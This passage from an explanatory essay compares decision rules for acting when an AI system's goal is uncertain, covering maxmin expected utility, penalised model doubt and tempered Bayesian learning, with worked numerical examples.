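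The decision-maker could notice that the scores vary more than expected, but wouldn't know why from the scores alone. Someone who attributed the extra variation to real differences between the options would shrink the scores by only a fifth and forecast 4.5 for the best of 100. To correct the mistake, they would need to see how earlier choices turned out. A fund manager sees those results every month. But if a goal omits something that nobody measures, its results look better than they are, and the record doesn't show the error.

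### Theories for people who distrust their models

Economists and statisticians have developed formal rules for when no single probability distribution deserves full trust. One such rule, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's *maxmin expected utility*, applies maximin to a set of distributions by selecting the action whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest.

Suppose one of two goals is right, and the first is right with probability between 0.3 and 0.7. Plan A is worth 10 if the first goal is right, Plan B is worth 10 if the second is right, and each is worth nothing otherwise. Plan C is worth 4 either way. The lowest expected utility is 3 for A and B and 4 for C, so the rule selects C.

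No single probability leads to that choice, because C is at least as good as A only if the probability of the first goal is 0.4 or less, and at least as good as B only if it is 0.6 or more. To include this caution in a mixture, as Armstrong proposes, the decision-maker has to change the values of the results as well as the probabilities. For example, if returns diminish so that a result of 10 is worth √10 and a result of 4 is worth 2, C is the best of the three plans when each goal has a probability of one half.

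The two approaches still rank a coin toss between A and B differently. The toss gives an even chance of serving the right goal, whichever it is, so under Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility rule it is worth 5 and beats C. With diminishing returns it is worth 1.6, because the result is still all or nothing, and C remains better. The maxmin rule can therefore justify randomising even when there is no opponent.

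The rule protects the decision-maker only if the set contains the right distribution. Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Lars Peter Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci relax this assumption. They start from a set of models that the decision-maker takes seriously but doesn't fully believe, and they also consider distributions outside it, with a penalty for distance. The value of an action is the minimum, over all distributions p, of

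expected utility under p + λ × (KL divergence of p from the nearest model in the set)

This extends Hansen and Sargent's penalty from one central model to a set of models, with λ corresponding to their θ. The table compares the three rules for the example. Ordinary expected utility uses a probability of 0.5, and the last rule uses λ = 5.

| Rule | Plan A or B | Plan C | Coin toss between A and B |
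|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Maxmin with doubt about the models | 1.5 | 4 | 5 |

As λ grows, the value of A under the last rule rises toward 3, the maxmin figure, and as λ approaches zero, it falls toward zero, A's worst result. The rule gives no protection against an event to which every model assigns zero probability, because the KL divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives such an event a positive probability.

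Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen studied Bayesian learning when every model under consideration is wrong. In their simulations, the models gave every observation the same noise level although the true level varied, and ordinary Bayesian learning settled on needlessly complicated formulas that predicted badly. Their remedy is to learn more slowly by raising the likelihood of the data to a power η below 1 before applying Bayes' rule.

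Such overconfidence can arise when a learner estimates a coin's chance of heads. Suppose the coin is fair, but the learner considers only two possibilities, a 40% or a 60% chance of heads, and at first thinks them equally likely. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100. If there are 100 more heads, the odds in favour of 60% are 1.5¹⁰⁰ to 1, so the learner is practically certain that the chance of heads is 60%. A learner who bet using the Kelly formula would then stake 20% of their wealth on each toss of a fair coin. With η = 0.01, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, the predicted chance of heads is 52%, and the stake is 4%.

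Grünwald and van Ommen choose η by checking how well the learner predicts each new observation, so their method needs a stream of observations. It can help with a goal if people regularly report what they think of the results, but it can't correct for something that never appears in those reports.

All these theories take the value of each outcome as given and treat only the facts as uncertain. Applying them to an uncertain goal requires treating which goal is right as another uncertain fact and scoring all the goals on a common scale. In a weighted average of the goals, multiplying one goal's scores by ten has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten, and no evidence about the world settles which scale is correct.

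Armstrong's position therefore requires a list that contains everything of value, a common scale and roughly the right penalty for losing each item, though his own example shows that the probabilities can be rough. Demski's position assumes an optimiser strong enough to find the plans on which the mixture and the true goal disagree. A rough mixture may work well for an optimiser that compares a few familiar plans, because it may never find such a plan. Maxmin expected utility requires a set of probability distributions that includes the right one, instead of exact probabilities, and the rule from Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues requires only a set that comes close. None of these rules can protect a feature missing from every goal on the list, unless it happens to rise and fall with a feature that is included.
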